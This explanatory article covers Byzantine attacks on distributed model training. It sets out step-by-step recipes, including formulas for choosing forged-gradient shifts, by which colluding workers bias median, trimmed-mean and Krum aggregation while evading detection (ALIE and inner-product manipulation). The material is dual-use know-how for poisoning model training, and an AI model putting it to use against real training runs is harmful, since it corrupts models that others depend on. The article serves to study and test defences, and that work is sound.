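# Small-bias gradient attacks on median and Krum aggregation

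## How does a server combine gradients from workers it cannot trust?

Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the study of how to train one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may return false results. Usually, a server holds the model and n workers each compute a gradient, which describes how the model should change. The server then combines the gradients, ordinarily by averaging them, but one dishonest worker can ruin an average. From 2017 onward, researchers proposed more robust rules, including versions of the median and a rule named Krum. In 2019, two research groups showed that colluding workers can defeat those rules with gradients that look unremarkable.

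Workers can send false results because of software bugs, hardware faults or corrupt datasets, as well as because someone has hijacked them (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, *AGGREGATHOR*). Inside one company's data centre, accidents are the main cause, and many of them are visible. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues report in *Agora* (2026) that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from faulty GPUs or memory.

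Combining gradients safely is harder when strangers own the machines. In federated learning, hospitals, banks or phone users keep their data and send only model updates, so the server never sees the data behind an update. Other projects train over the open internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that anyone with enough hardware could help train. *Agora* reports on an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, trained over 40 days, with machines joining and leaving throughout.

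### One step of training

A model's parameters are a long list of numbers, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on the data. The gradient of the loss is a vector that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples.

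The distributed, synchronous version of SGD repeats four operations:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters to all n workers.
2. Each worker draws its own batch, computes the gradient on it, and sends the result back.
3. The server waits for the n vectors and turns them into one, using an aggregation rule F.
4. The server moves the parameters a short way against the combined vector.

In symbols, with $x_t$ for the parameters at step t, $v_i$ for the vector from worker i, and $\gamma$ for the step size (the learning rate):

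$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma \, F(v_1, \ldots, v_n)$$

In some practical systems, workers combine several training steps into one update. In *Covenant-72B*, each participant runs 30 steps alone and then sends the total change in its parameters, which saves bandwidth. The server must still produce one vector from the n it receives.

### Why honest gradients disagree

Even when every worker is honest and draws from the same pool of data, their gradients differ because their batches differ. One batch of photographs may contain more cats and another more badly lit images, so each moves the parameters in a slightly different direction. Each honest gradient is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible batches equals the true gradient.

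The gradient noise, σ, is the standard deviation of an honest worker's gradient around the true gradient. Each parameter has its own σ, though most analyses use one number for all of them. Averaging over b examples divides the standard deviation of a single example's gradient by √b, so a worker must quadruple its batch size to halve its noise.

The noise in a gradient adds up across parameters, so in a large model honest gradients are typically far from the true one. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, write the expected squared distance between an honest gradient and the true one as dσ², where d is the number of parameters. The typical distance is then about σ√d, or 1,000σ for a model with a million parameters, even though the typical deviation in any one parameter is only about σ. Honest gradients are also far from each other, so any rule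 that judges gradients by distance has to tolerate large distances between honest gradients.

Averaging is the natural way to reduce noise in the workers' gradients. If each honest worker's gradient has standard deviation σ, the average over n of them has standard deviation σ/√n, because their errors are independent and partly cancel. A robust rule should preserve as much of this noise reduction as it can.

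### One worker can move an average anywhere

Take a single parameter and four workers. Three honest workers send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. An attacker controls the fourth and wants the server to use −5, so the fourth worker sends −23:

$$\frac{0.8 + 1.0 + 1.2 - 23}{4} = -5$$

The attacker can move the average to any target in the same way, by submitting n times the target minus the sum of the honest values. Using a weighted average doesn't help. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single worker can make any weighted sum with non-zero weights equal any vector it chooses, in any number of dimensions. The server could set the attacker's weight to zero only if it knew which worker was the attacker.

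The server can't tell which workers to trust without a lot of extra computation. It could give several workers the same batch and compare their gradients, but this duplicates work, which defeats the purpose of using many machines. A scheme named Draco does use this kind of redundancy, with each worker computing several gradients per step. Most researchers instead look for a rule F that combines the gradients into a tolerable result without identifying the bad workers.

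### The threat model

A Byzantine worker may send the server anything. The term "Byzantine" comes from 1982 work by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on computer systems whose parts can fail in arbitrary ways. It covers accidental faults, such as a broken memory chip, as well as sabotage, but the attacks discussed here are deliberate.

Papers on robust aggregation share most of their assumptions. Of the n workers, m are Byzantine, and the attacker share, δ = m/n, is less than one half. This limit is unavoidable because a server facing two equal groups has no basis for preferring either. The Byzantine workers collude, know the aggregation rule, and in the worst case see all the honest gradients before choosing their own. The server is honest. It may know m, or an upper limit on m, but not which workers are Byzantine, and *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) allows their identities to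 change from one step to the next. The standard analyses also assume that all honest workers sample from the same data.

Theorists assume that the attacker sees every honest gradient because a defence that holds against the best-informed attacker also holds against the others. In practice, attackers can succeed with much less information. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) points out that the attackers' own machines also draw from the common data. If the attackers control enough machines, they can compute honest gradients on them and use these to estimate the mean and spread of the other workers' gradients.

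### Four rules on one example

The rules can be worked out by hand for a small example in which five workers train a model with two parameters. Workers A, B, C and D are honest, while E is Byzantine and sends a gradient that is a gross outlier.

| Worker | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| D | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| E (Byzantine) | −49 | 52 |

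The mean of the honest workers' gradients is (1.0, 2.0). The mean of all five gradients is (−9, 12), which has the wrong sign for parameter 1 and is six times the correct value for parameter 2.

To compute the **coordinate-wise median**, the server takes the middle of the n values for each parameter separately. For parameter 1 the sorted values are −49, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4, so the median is 0.9. For parameter 2 it is 2.1. No worker sent the resulting vector, (0.9, 2.1), because its first entry comes from A and its second from D. Making E's values a thousand times larger would not change the output. As long as honest workers are in the majority, the median of each parameter stays between the lowest and highest honest values, but it can fall anywhere in that range.

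**Trimmed mean** also works parameter by parameter, but it averages several central values and so keeps some of the noise reduction that the median loses. The name covers two procedures. In the one described in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), the server removes a fixed fraction of the values from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. A server that expects m attackers drops the m largest and the m smallest values. With m = 1, that leaves 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 for parameter 1, and the output is (0.87, 2.1). Trimming removes E's −49, but it also removes B's 1.4, an honest value at the other end of the list.

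The other procedure starts from the median and averages the values nearest to it. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, keep the nearest n − m values and call the rule "mean around median". In the example, it keeps all four honest values for each parameter and returns exactly (1.0, 2.0). A stricter version keeps only n − 2m values, three in this case, and gives (0.87, 2.1) again. This version is the last stage of Bulyan, which first selects a set of candidates by applying Krum or a similar rule repeatedly.

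Krum, a rule introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole vectors and outputs one of them unchanged. Two colluding attackers can defeat a simpler rule of this kind, which picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose three honest workers send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for a single parameter, one attacker sends 97, and the other sends 25. The 97 raises the mean of all five values to exactly 25. The value nearest the mean always has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks the second attacker's 25.

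Krum avoids this by leaving distant vectors out of the sum. Each vector's score counts only its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-m-2} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

The server outputs the vector with the lowest score. In the five-worker example, n − m − 2 is 2, so each score is the sum of the squared distances to a vector's two nearest neighbours. The squared distance from D to A is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, and from D to B it is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, so D scores 0.38. A scores 0.39, B 0.51 and C 0.79. E's two nearest neighbours are about 70 units away, so its score is about 9,920. Krum outputs D's vector, (1.1, 2.1), unaltered.

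Krum needs slightly more honest workers than the median because its proof requires 2m + 2 < n. With 25 workers, the median can tolerate 12 attackers and Krum 11. Krum also discards most of what the workers computed, because it keeps only one vector. Multi-Krum discards less by averaging several of the lowest-scoring vectors. In the example, averaging the best four gives the honest mean. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, though Krum remains popular in research. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), on models that a few hospitals train together, still presents the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum as the standard defences.

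### What the rules take for granted

E was easy to handle because its vector was absurd, and early tests of these rules used similar attackers. In 2018 experiments by Xie and colleagues, 20 workers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with six of the 20 gradients replaced by random noise of standard deviation 200. Averaging failed, but the robust rules worked with only small differences between them, and mean around median did as well as if there had been no attack. Another attack in the same paper scaled the sum of all the gradients by a large negative number to move the model far in the wrong direction.

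Behind such tests lies the assumption that a harmful vector must lie far from the rest. It is a reasonable thing to believe about SGD, which runs on noisy gradients anyway. If a forged gradient is no further from the mean than an honest one, it seems to be just one more noisy gradient, and training copes with thousands of those. The same concern with size appears in *Covenant-72B*, where the system rescales contributions relative to their median length before averaging them, so that no abnormally large one can dominate. (That project does not rely on size alone. A validator also tests some contributions on small batches of data, to see whether they actually lower the loss.)

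The theorems about these rules do not assume that an attacker must make large changes to do serious harm. The proof for Krum, for instance, allows the chosen vector to be Byzantine and limits how far it can then lie from the true gradient. But it does not follow that a vector within this limit is harmless. Yin and colleagues warned in 2018 that moderate values, which are hard to detect, can do significant damage, but their warning concerned servers that simply average. In 2019, Baruch and colleagues argued more generally that earlier attacks and defences had both wrongly assumed that serious harm requires large changes.

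*A Little Is Enough* describes an attack of the same name (ALIE) in which every Byzantine worker sends the honest mean gradient shifted by z standard deviations in every coordinate, with z small enough for the result to pass as an ordinary gradient. In inner-product manipulation (IPM), the attack from *Fall of Empires*, every Byzantine worker sends −ε times the honest mean gradient so that the combined update points away from descent.

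IPM attacks are not always small. Xie and colleagues used a small ε against Krum, where the forged vectors have to be close to the honest ones, but large negative multiples against the median. Both papers dispute the belief that an output close enough to the honest mean is safe. Both attacks have since become routine tests for new defences. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) include them in *ByzFL*, a software library for comparing aggregation rules, with versions that search for the most damaging z or ε at each step. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) counts both among the state-of-the-art gradient attacks.

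## How can gradients inside the honest spread move a median?

A minority of colluding workers can't push a coordinate-wise median out of the range of honest values, but they can move it within that range. In the earlier five-worker example, the honest values for parameter 1 were 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4. The Byzantine worker, E, sent −49, and the median was 0.9. If E had sent 1.0, the median would have been 1.0. If E had sent either 1.3 or 1.3 million, it would have been 1.1. So E can set the median anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, but not outside that interval.

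This window widens as the number of attackers grows. Suppose n is odd and all m Byzantine workers send the same value v. The median reaches v only if at least (n + 1)/2 of the n values are v or more. The attackers supply m of these, so the other s = (n + 1)/2 − m must come from honest workers whose batches happen to give high values. Once v passes the s-th largest honest value, the median stays at that honest value, however large v becomes. The median therefore cannot rise above the s-th largest honest value or, by symmetry, fall below the s-th smallest.

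With 12 attackers among 51 workers, s is 14, so the attackers can raise the median no higher than the 14th largest of the 39 honest values. With 25 attackers, s is 1, and they can put the median anywhere in the honest range.

### The recipe for A Little Is Enough

The ALIE attack uses this count to decide how far to shift the forged gradients. As Baruch and colleagues describe it, the attackers do the following at each training step:

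1. For each parameter j, they estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest gradients.
2. They count the honest workers they need for a majority, $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - m$. (For odd n this is the s above.)
3. They find z, the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which they can expect about s honest values to lie.
4. Every attacker sends the same vector, whose j-th entry is $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$.

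The recipe assumes that the honest values for each parameter follow a normal distribution. A standard table then gives Φ(z), the share of values below the mean plus z standard deviations. The same z works in both directions because the distribution is symmetric.

For the estimates in step 1, Baruch and colleagues say that the attackers' own data suffice if they control a "representative portion" of the workers. A NeurIPS reviewer asked what a representative portion was, and whether the 12 attackers in the experiments could see the other workers' data. This matters because the average of 12 honest values has a standard error of σ/√12, or about 0.29σ, which is almost as large as some of the shifts the attackers are trying to produce. The attackers could reduce this error by computing on larger batches. The error also varies randomly from step to step, whereas the shift they add always has the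 same sign.

The attackers don't need to know which way the true gradient points. ALIE adds a positive shift to every parameter's gradient, which enlarges the positive entries and shrinks or reverses the negative ones. After the server's update, every parameter is slightly lower than it would have been without the attack.

### Finding z

Baruch and colleagues give the example of 50 workers, of whom 24 are Byzantine. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest values beyond their own. The preprint of the paper chooses the largest z that satisfies

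$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n} = \frac{50-2}{50} = 0.96$$

and so arrives at z = 1.75. But this fraction treats all 50 workers as draws from the honest distribution, when only 26 of them are. Of 26 honest values, on average only one lies more than 1.75σ above the mean, and the chance that two or more do is about 28%.

Counting honest workers only, the condition becomes

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-m-s}{n-m} = \frac{26-2}{26} \approx 0.923$$

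which gives z ≈ 1.43. At this distance the expected number of honest values further out is two, as the attackers need, and the chance of getting at least two is about 60%. That's still short of the "high probability" that the preprint promises, because the formula only makes the average count come out right.

The conference version appears to have used the corrected fraction. A NeurIPS reviewer's suggested rewording of the paper's formula for z has (n − m − s)/(n − m) on the right-hand side. Later code followed this version, including the experiments in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), which credit the honest-only formula to Baruch and colleagues. With 25 workers and 11 attackers, it gives z ≈ 1.06, whereas the preprint's formula would have given 1.41.

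In both examples, attackers make up just under half of the workers. With a smaller share of attackers, z drops quickly. For 51 workers and 12 attackers, as in several of the original experiments, s is 14 and the honest-only fraction is 25/39, or 0.641, so z is only about 0.36. The preprint's formula gives 0.60. Yet Baruch and colleagues tested convergence with shifts of up to 1.5σ, reasoning that the example with 24 attackers out of 50 workers allowed 1.75σ and that they should leave some room for estimation errors. They also noted that the permitted z grows with the number of workers. This is true if the attackers remain one or two workers short of a majority, but 12 out of 51 is far from a majority.

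A large z is easier to justify against Bulyan, which selects n − 2m candidates before it trims. If Bulyan selects all 12 forged vectors among its 27 candidates, the attackers need only two honest candidates to lie beyond them. The honest-only formula then gives a z of about 1.11, and the preprint's formula gives 1.45. Both figures assume that the honest candidates keep their original spread, which is doubtful because the selection favours central vectors.

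Many later papers skip the calculation and set z by hand. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* uses z = 1 throughout, and *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) uses z = 1.5 with 30% of workers Byzantine. In the second paper, the attackers also compute the mean and standard deviation over all workers. Results reported for "the ALIE attack" can therefore come from quite different forged gradients.

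With 12 attackers out of 51, setting z = 1, as in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026), instead of the "correct" 0.36 would not weaken the attack on the median itself. When the forged values are well above the honest ones, the median is the 14th largest of the 39 honest values. For normally distributed gradients, that value lies on average 0.39σ above the mean. Only the rank of the forged values counts, so it makes no difference whether they are 3σ or a million σ away. At z = 0.36, the attack does slightly worse. The median can't rise above 0.36σ, and it falls below that whenever too few honest values are high, so its average shift is about 0.3σ.

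All these shifts are multiples of σ, so their effect depends on how noisy the gradients are. If σ is a hundredth of the true gradient, a shift of 0.4σ hardly matters. Baruch and colleagues write in the abstract of their conference version that the attack needs the variance between workers to be "high enough". A NeurIPS reviewer thought this requirement was the central issue and complained that the paper had not analysed it further.

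### The median's maximum bias

Statisticians had worked out the largest possible shift of a median long before anyone applied it to gradients. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, derives it in one line. Suppose there are very many workers, and that a share δ of them send values far above all the honest ones. Half of all the values lie below the median, and these are all honest. If the median is b standard deviations above the honest mean, a share Φ(b) of the honest values lies below it, and honest values make up 1 − δ of the total. Therefore

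$$(1-\delta)\,\Phi(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Phi(b) = \frac{1}{2(1-\delta)}$$

The honest-only formula for z has the same limit. As n grows, s/n approaches 1/2 − δ, and (n − m − s)/(n − m) approaches 1/(2(1 − δ)), so ALIE's z is the median's maximum bias for a finite number of workers. For δ = 12/51, the limit is 0.40σ, close to the 0.39σ from counting ranks.

*Efficiency Constrained Bias Robust Estimation of Location* (Martin and Zamar, 1991) gives the same expression and traces it to a result Peter Huber proved in 1964. Huber considered normal data in which values from an arbitrary distribution replace a fixed share of the original values. For large samples, the median has the smallest maximum bias of any translation-equivariant estimate. An estimate is translation-equivariant if adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate, as with the mean,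 the median and the trimmed mean. So for a single parameter with normal noise, a server can't reduce the worst-case shift by switching from the median to another rule of this type.

The shift is larger if the adversary can choose which values to corrupt after seeing them. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) defines the m-sensitivity of an estimate as the largest change possible from altering any m of the n observed values. For the median of 51 honest values, the worst case is making the 12 lowest values huge, which moves the median from the 26th value to the 38th, or by about 0.6σ. The preprint's formula for z gives roughly the same shift. That formula would suit an attacker who could take over the lowest-valued workers separately for each parameter. In distributed training, the attackers control the same machines for every parameter, and what those machines would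 honestly have sent is a matter of chance.

Ke and Avella Medina introduced their measure because the usual one, the breakdown point, covers only unlimited damage. It is the share of bad values needed to move an estimate arbitrarily far, which is about one half for the median. Twelve bad workers out of 51 are below that share, but they can still shift every parameter's gradient by 0.4σ.

### Why the forged values stay small

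Since the median ignores the size of extreme values, attackers who knew the server used it would have no reason to stay inside the honest spread. They stay inside to get past other rules and avoid detection. The same forged ALIE vector works against several defences, which Baruch and colleagues present as a strength because the attackers needn't know which one the server has chosen.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) describes the attack as statistically indistinguishable from an honest run in any single iteration. This is fair for one parameter at one step, since a forged value 0.36σ above the mean is ordinary and many honest workers send higher ones. It is less accurate for the whole set of vectors, because the attackers all send the same vector, which honest workers with different batches would almost never do. A server could look for duplicates, but the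 attackers could add a little noise to each copy.

The total distance from the mean could also reveal a forgery with a large z. A vector shifted by zσ in each of d parameters lies zσ√d from the honest mean, while an honest vector is typically about σ√d away. With z = 0.36, the forged vector is much closer to the mean than most honest ones, but with z = 1.5 it is 1.5 times as far away as a typical honest vector, even though no single entry looks unusual. If the noise in different parameters is roughly independent, hardly any honest vector in a large model would be that far away. Krum scores whole vectors by distance, so z has a different role in attacks on Krum.

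### The trimmed mean

ALIE was designed with the trimmed mean in mind, but "trimmed mean" refers to rules that the attack affects very differently. The version of Yin and colleagues trims m values from each end. When forged values are far above the rest, the server discards them, but it also discards the m lowest honest values. The average of what remains is too high because the trimming removed honest values only from the low end.

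For 12 attackers among 51 workers, this raises the trimmed mean by about 0.5σ, compared with 0.4σ for the median. Increasing the forged values never reduces the shift, because raising one input can't lower a mean trimmed by rank. The table gives the largest shifts for normal noise and many workers, assuming the server trims exactly the attackers' share from each end.

| Attacker share (δ) | Largest shift of the median | Largest shift of the trimmed mean |
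|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.21σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 0.42σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 0.69σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.09σ |
| 48% | 1.77σ | 1.88σ |

The median does better in every row, as Huber's result implies, but it has more random noise than the mean when nobody is attacking. Martin and Zamar put its efficiency for normal data at 2/π, so a median of 100 honest values is about as precise as a mean of 64.

The ranking of the two rules also depends on the shape of the noise. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) collects results on the error that no estimator can avoid when an adversary corrupts a share α of the data. For normal data, this error is proportional to α. For the broader class of sub-Gaussian distributions, which can be lopsided but have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, it grows as α√log(1/α), and the trimmed mean achieves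 this rate. If the data merely have a finite variance, the unavoidable error is of order √α, so attackers can cause more error when the tails are heavier.

Some versions of the trimmed mean instead keep the values nearest to the median, so they discard forged values that are too far away. The rule of Xie and colleagues keeps n − m values, which is 39 in the example with 12 attackers among 51 workers. If the attackers send values 10σ above the mean, the server discards all 12 and averages the 39 honest values. If they send values only 1σ above it, the server keeps all 12 and discards 12 honest values, most of them low, which makes the result about 0.5σ too high.

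Baruch and colleagues tested the stricter version, which keeps only n − 2m values. Forged values at 1σ shift its output by more than 0.5σ, while very distant ones shift it by about a quarter of σ, only because they drag the median upwards and change which honest values the server keeps. Against these rules, small forgeries do more harm than large ones. Baruch and colleagues treated the three versions as similar in their analysis, but an attacker choosing z would need to know which one the server used.

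A plain average has no such ceiling, but it dilutes small forgeries. Baruch and colleagues calculated that if 24% of workers send values 1.5σ too high, the average moves by 0.24 × 1.5σ = 0.36σ. The median moves by about 0.4σ under the same attack, so it gives no more protection than the average against forgeries of this size.

### Inner-product manipulation

ALIE shifts every parameter in the same direction, regardless of the true gradient. In inner-product manipulation, the attackers instead compute or estimate the honest mean $\bar{v}$ and all send $-\varepsilon\bar{v}$, so each entry they send has the opposite sign to the corresponding entry of $\bar{v}$.

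The name comes from the condition that the attack violates. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. A small enough step against the server's combined vector lowers the loss only if that vector has a positive inner product with the true gradient. Xie and colleagues therefore proposed that a robust rule should at least keep this inner product nonnegative on average. A vector can satisfy the distance bounds in earlier theorems, which they did not dispute, and still point in the wrong direction.

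Their theorem on the median covers the worst case, in which the attackers are one short of half. There are h honest workers and h − 1 attackers. Every parameter's honest gradient has a standard deviation of at least σ, and g is the true gradient. The theorem states that if

$$\max_j |g_j| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{h-1}}$$

then there are forged gradients for which the expected median has a negative inner product with g.

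The proof treats one parameter at a time. Suppose its true gradient is positive. The attackers send h − 1 forged values, all below the smallest honest value. The median of the 2h − 1 values is the hth smallest, which is therefore the smallest honest value. The remaining step is to show that this value is negative on average.

For this, Xie and colleagues use an inequality about order statistics, the values of a sample sorted by size. In any set of h numbers, the smallest lies at least 1/√(h − 1) standard deviations below the mean. The closest it can get is when h − 1 of the numbers are equal and sit just below the mean, with a single high value balancing them. From this they conclude that the expected smallest honest value is at most

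$$g_j - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{h-1}}$$

which is negative under the theorem's condition. If the true gradient is negative, the attackers send values above the largest honest one and the argument runs in mirror image. The expected median then has the wrong sign for every parameter with a non-zero gradient, so the inner product is negative.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with two forged values, −4 and −2, and three honest ones, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five values is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter the wrong way. The honest values have a standard deviation of 0.163, and dividing by √2 gives 0.115, slightly more than the mean, so the inequality guarantees that the smallest honest value is negative. Smaller forged values would also have worked. If both attackers had sent −0.05, which is within the honest range, the median would have been −0.05,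 which also has the wrong sign.

However, the theorem is too general as stated. The inequality holds for the standard deviation of the h values in a sample, but the theorem uses the standard deviation of the distribution they come from. For example, a parameter's gradient may be zero on most batches and positive on a few. Its mean can be small enough to meet the theorem's condition, but no honest value is negative, so the median can't be negative either.

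For normal noise, the conclusion holds whenever there are at least three honest workers, and for much larger gradients than the theorem covers. With 13 honest workers and 12 attackers, the theorem requires each true gradient to be below 0.29σ. But the smallest of 13 normal values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attackers can reverse the expected median for any gradient smaller than 1.67σ. The gap widens with more workers, because the theorem's threshold shrinks as h grows while the smallest honest value moves further from the mean. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives a bound on the median's error that grows at the same slow rate. With k corrupted values out of n, the error is at most of order σ√log(en/(n − 2k)), where e is the base of natural logarithms. When the attackers are one short of half, n − 2k is 1 and the bound becomes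 σ√log(en).

Fewer attackers can still reverse the median when the true gradient is smaller. With 12 out of 51, they can lower the expected median by 0.39σ, enough to reverse it for any parameter whose true gradient is less than 0.39σ. Early in training, many gradients may be too large for this. The median becomes easier to reverse as training converges because, as Xie and colleagues point out, the true gradient approaches zero while the noise from sampling batches remains.

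When the gradient is small compared with the noise, attackers need a large multiplier ε to force the median down to the smallest honest value. If the true gradient is 0.1σ and there are 13 honest workers, the smallest honest value is typically around −1.57σ, so ε must be about 16. A smaller multiplier still reverses the median's sign. With 12 attackers and ε = 3, the forged value is about −0.3σ, which usually lies inside the honest range and so becomes the median. ByzFL's *Byzantine Client* lets the user choose the multiplier and uses 3.0 in its example.

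A fixed ε weakens the attack near a solution, because a multiple of a small gradient is itself small. ALIE doesn't have this limitation, since its shift is proportional to the noise. Attackers who know that the server uses the median can also avoid it by following the theorem's proof directly instead of using a fixed multiple. For each parameter, they send a value far beyond the honest range, on the side opposite to the true gradient.

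## Why does Krum choose the forged gradient?

Krum selects the vector with the closest neighbours, and in a large model a forged gradient can have closer neighbours than any honest one. According to Baruch and colleagues, ALIE succeeds against Krum because even the best honest gradient is far from the mean in at least a few parameters, whereas the forged one is only slightly away from the mean in each.

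### Distances in a large model

Let S be the sum of the noise variances of all d parameters (dσ² if each variance is σ²). The squared distance from an honest gradient to the mean is about S. The errors of two honest gradients are independent, so their variances add, and the squared distance between the gradients is about 2S.

In a large model these distances barely vary. The smaller of the two networks that Baruch and colleagues attacked has almost 80,000 parameters. If the noise in each parameter were independent and normal, an honest gradient's squared distance from the mean would typically differ from S by about 0.5%. So no honest worker sends a gradient near the mean, even though the mean is closer to every honest gradient than any other honest gradient is.

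ALIE puts the forged vector in this empty region. It shifts each parameter by z standard deviations from the mean, so the forged vector's squared distance from the mean is z²S. Honest errors are as likely to point towards the shift as away from it, so the squared distance from the forged vector to each honest gradient is about (1 + z²)S. For any z below 1, this is less than the 2S between two honest gradients.

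*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) lists reliance on distance as one of Krum's two important limitations, because distances become "almost meaningless" in very high dimensions. Distances still work well against a gross outlier, but a low Krum score is no evidence that a vector is honest.

### Krum's scores under attack

With 51 workers and 12 attackers, Krum adds up the squared distances from each vector to its 37 nearest neighbours. A forged vector has 11 identical copies at distance zero, so only 26 honest neighbours contribute to its score:

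$$s_{\text{forged}} = 26(1+z^2)S$$

If z is 1 or more, an honest worker's 37 nearest neighbours are all honest, and its score is 37 × 2S = 74S. If z is below 1, its nearest neighbours are the 12 forged vectors and 25 honest ones, and its score is 12(1 + z²)S + 25 × 2S = (62 + 12z²)S.

| Shift z | Forged score | Honest score | Krum's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 29.4S | 63.6S | Forged |
| 1.00 | 52.0S | 74.0S | Forged |
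| 1.25 | 66.6S | 74.0S | Forged |
| 1.50 | 84.5S | 74.0S | Honest |

The scores are equal when 26(1 + z²) = 74, at z ≈ 1.36. The same calculation for any n and m shows that the forged copies win when

$$z^2 < \frac{n-3}{n-2m-1}$$

The limit rises steeply as the number of attackers approaches the maximum Krum is meant to tolerate. With 11 attackers among 25 workers, the limit is about 3.3, so Krum would accept a vector more than three times as far from the mean as an honest one.

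The copies matter only when z is above 1. A single forged vector, sent while the other 11 attackers behave honestly, has no copies at distance zero and scores 37(1 + z²)S. When z is below 1, an honest worker scores (1 + z²)S + 36 × 2S, which is higher, so Krum chooses the forged vector. Baruch and colleagues point out that only one worker needs to send the forged vector, while a few others help to estimate the mean and the standard deviations. This also leaves no duplicates for the server to notice. In their experiments with z = 1, Krum was already vulnerable when 5% of the 51 workers were attackers. That is two or three workers, for which the formula gives limits on z of 1.02 and 1.04.

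Krum outputs a single vector, so the shift isn't averaged with the honest gradients. At z = 1, the forged vectors would move a plain average of all 51 gradients by 0.24σ in each parameter and can move the median by at most about 0.39σ, whereas they move Krum's output by the full σ. An honest gradient would be just as far from the mean, but its errors would have different signs in different parameters and would change with the next batch.

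### Selection at 1.5 standard deviations

According to these scores, Krum should reject a forgery at z = 1.5. But Baruch and colleagues report that Krum did worst of all the defences they tested at that z with 12 attackers, because it selected the forged vector.

Some of the things the idealised model leaves out make the result harder to explain. Noise varies between honest workers, and Krum rejects the forgery if even one of them has an unusually low score. The attackers also have to estimate the mean. If they average their own 12 honest gradients, the error adds about S/12 to the squared distance from the forged vector to each honest one, which lowers the limit from 1.36 to 1.33.

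Correlated noise could help or hurt the attackers. If errors in different parameters tend to rise and fall together, some honest gradients are much closer to the forged vector than others. This helps the attackers, because a forged vector's score leaves out the 13 most distant honest gradients, while an honest worker's score leaves out only one. But correlation also brings some honest gradients closer to the mean, which lowers their scores.

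The ALIE result would make sense if the experiments used code like FedSecurity's *bulyan_defense.py*, a published implementation that differs slightly from Krum's definition. The definition adds up squared distances to n − m − 2 neighbours, while FedSecurity's code adds up plain distances to n − m neighbours. Large distances then count for less, and the code selects the forged vector up to z ≈ 1.7. At z = 1.5 the forged vector scores about 50.5√S, against 55.5√S for an honest worker. Blades' *Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum* follows the definition more closely and squares the distances.

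### What Krum's proof allows

This is consistent with the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, which allows Krum to choose a Byzantine vector. To be chosen, such a vector must have a score no higher than any honest worker's. An honest worker has m + 1 vectors outside its neighbours, and at most m of them can be Byzantine, so at least one honest vector is further away than all of its neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues use this to bound the chosen vector's distance from the true gradient in terms of distances between honest workers.

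The resulting limit is η√S, where

$$\eta = \sqrt{2\left(n-m+\frac{m(n-m-2)+m^2(n-m-1)}{n-2m-2}\right)}$$

For 51 workers and 12 attackers, η is about 23.5. The most distant forgery that wins in the idealised model is 1.36√S from the mean, well within the limit of η√S. Blanchard and colleagues guarantee that Krum's expected output points in broadly the right direction only if the true gradient is longer than η√S. If the gradient were only as long as the noise, √S, each worker would need a batch about 550 times larger to meet this condition. They acknowledge that Byzantine workers can exploit the noise to bias the server's choice wherever the gradient is too small.

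### Inner-product manipulation against Krum

Xie and colleagues proved that IPM's forged vector, $-\varepsilon\bar{v}$ for an honest mean $\bar{v}$, can defeat Krum when there are as many attackers as Krum's proof permits, so that the number of honest workers, h, is m + 3. Their theorem makes three further assumptions:

- Every honest gradient lies within a distance $\lVert\bar{v}\rVert$ of the honest mean.
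- Any two honest gradients are at least β apart, and ε is small enough that $\varepsilon\lVert\bar{v}\rVert \le \beta$.
- There are enough honest workers:

$$h > \frac{2(\varepsilon+2)^2}{\varepsilon^2} + 2$$

Krum then outputs $-\varepsilon\bar{v}$, and the server moves the model uphill.

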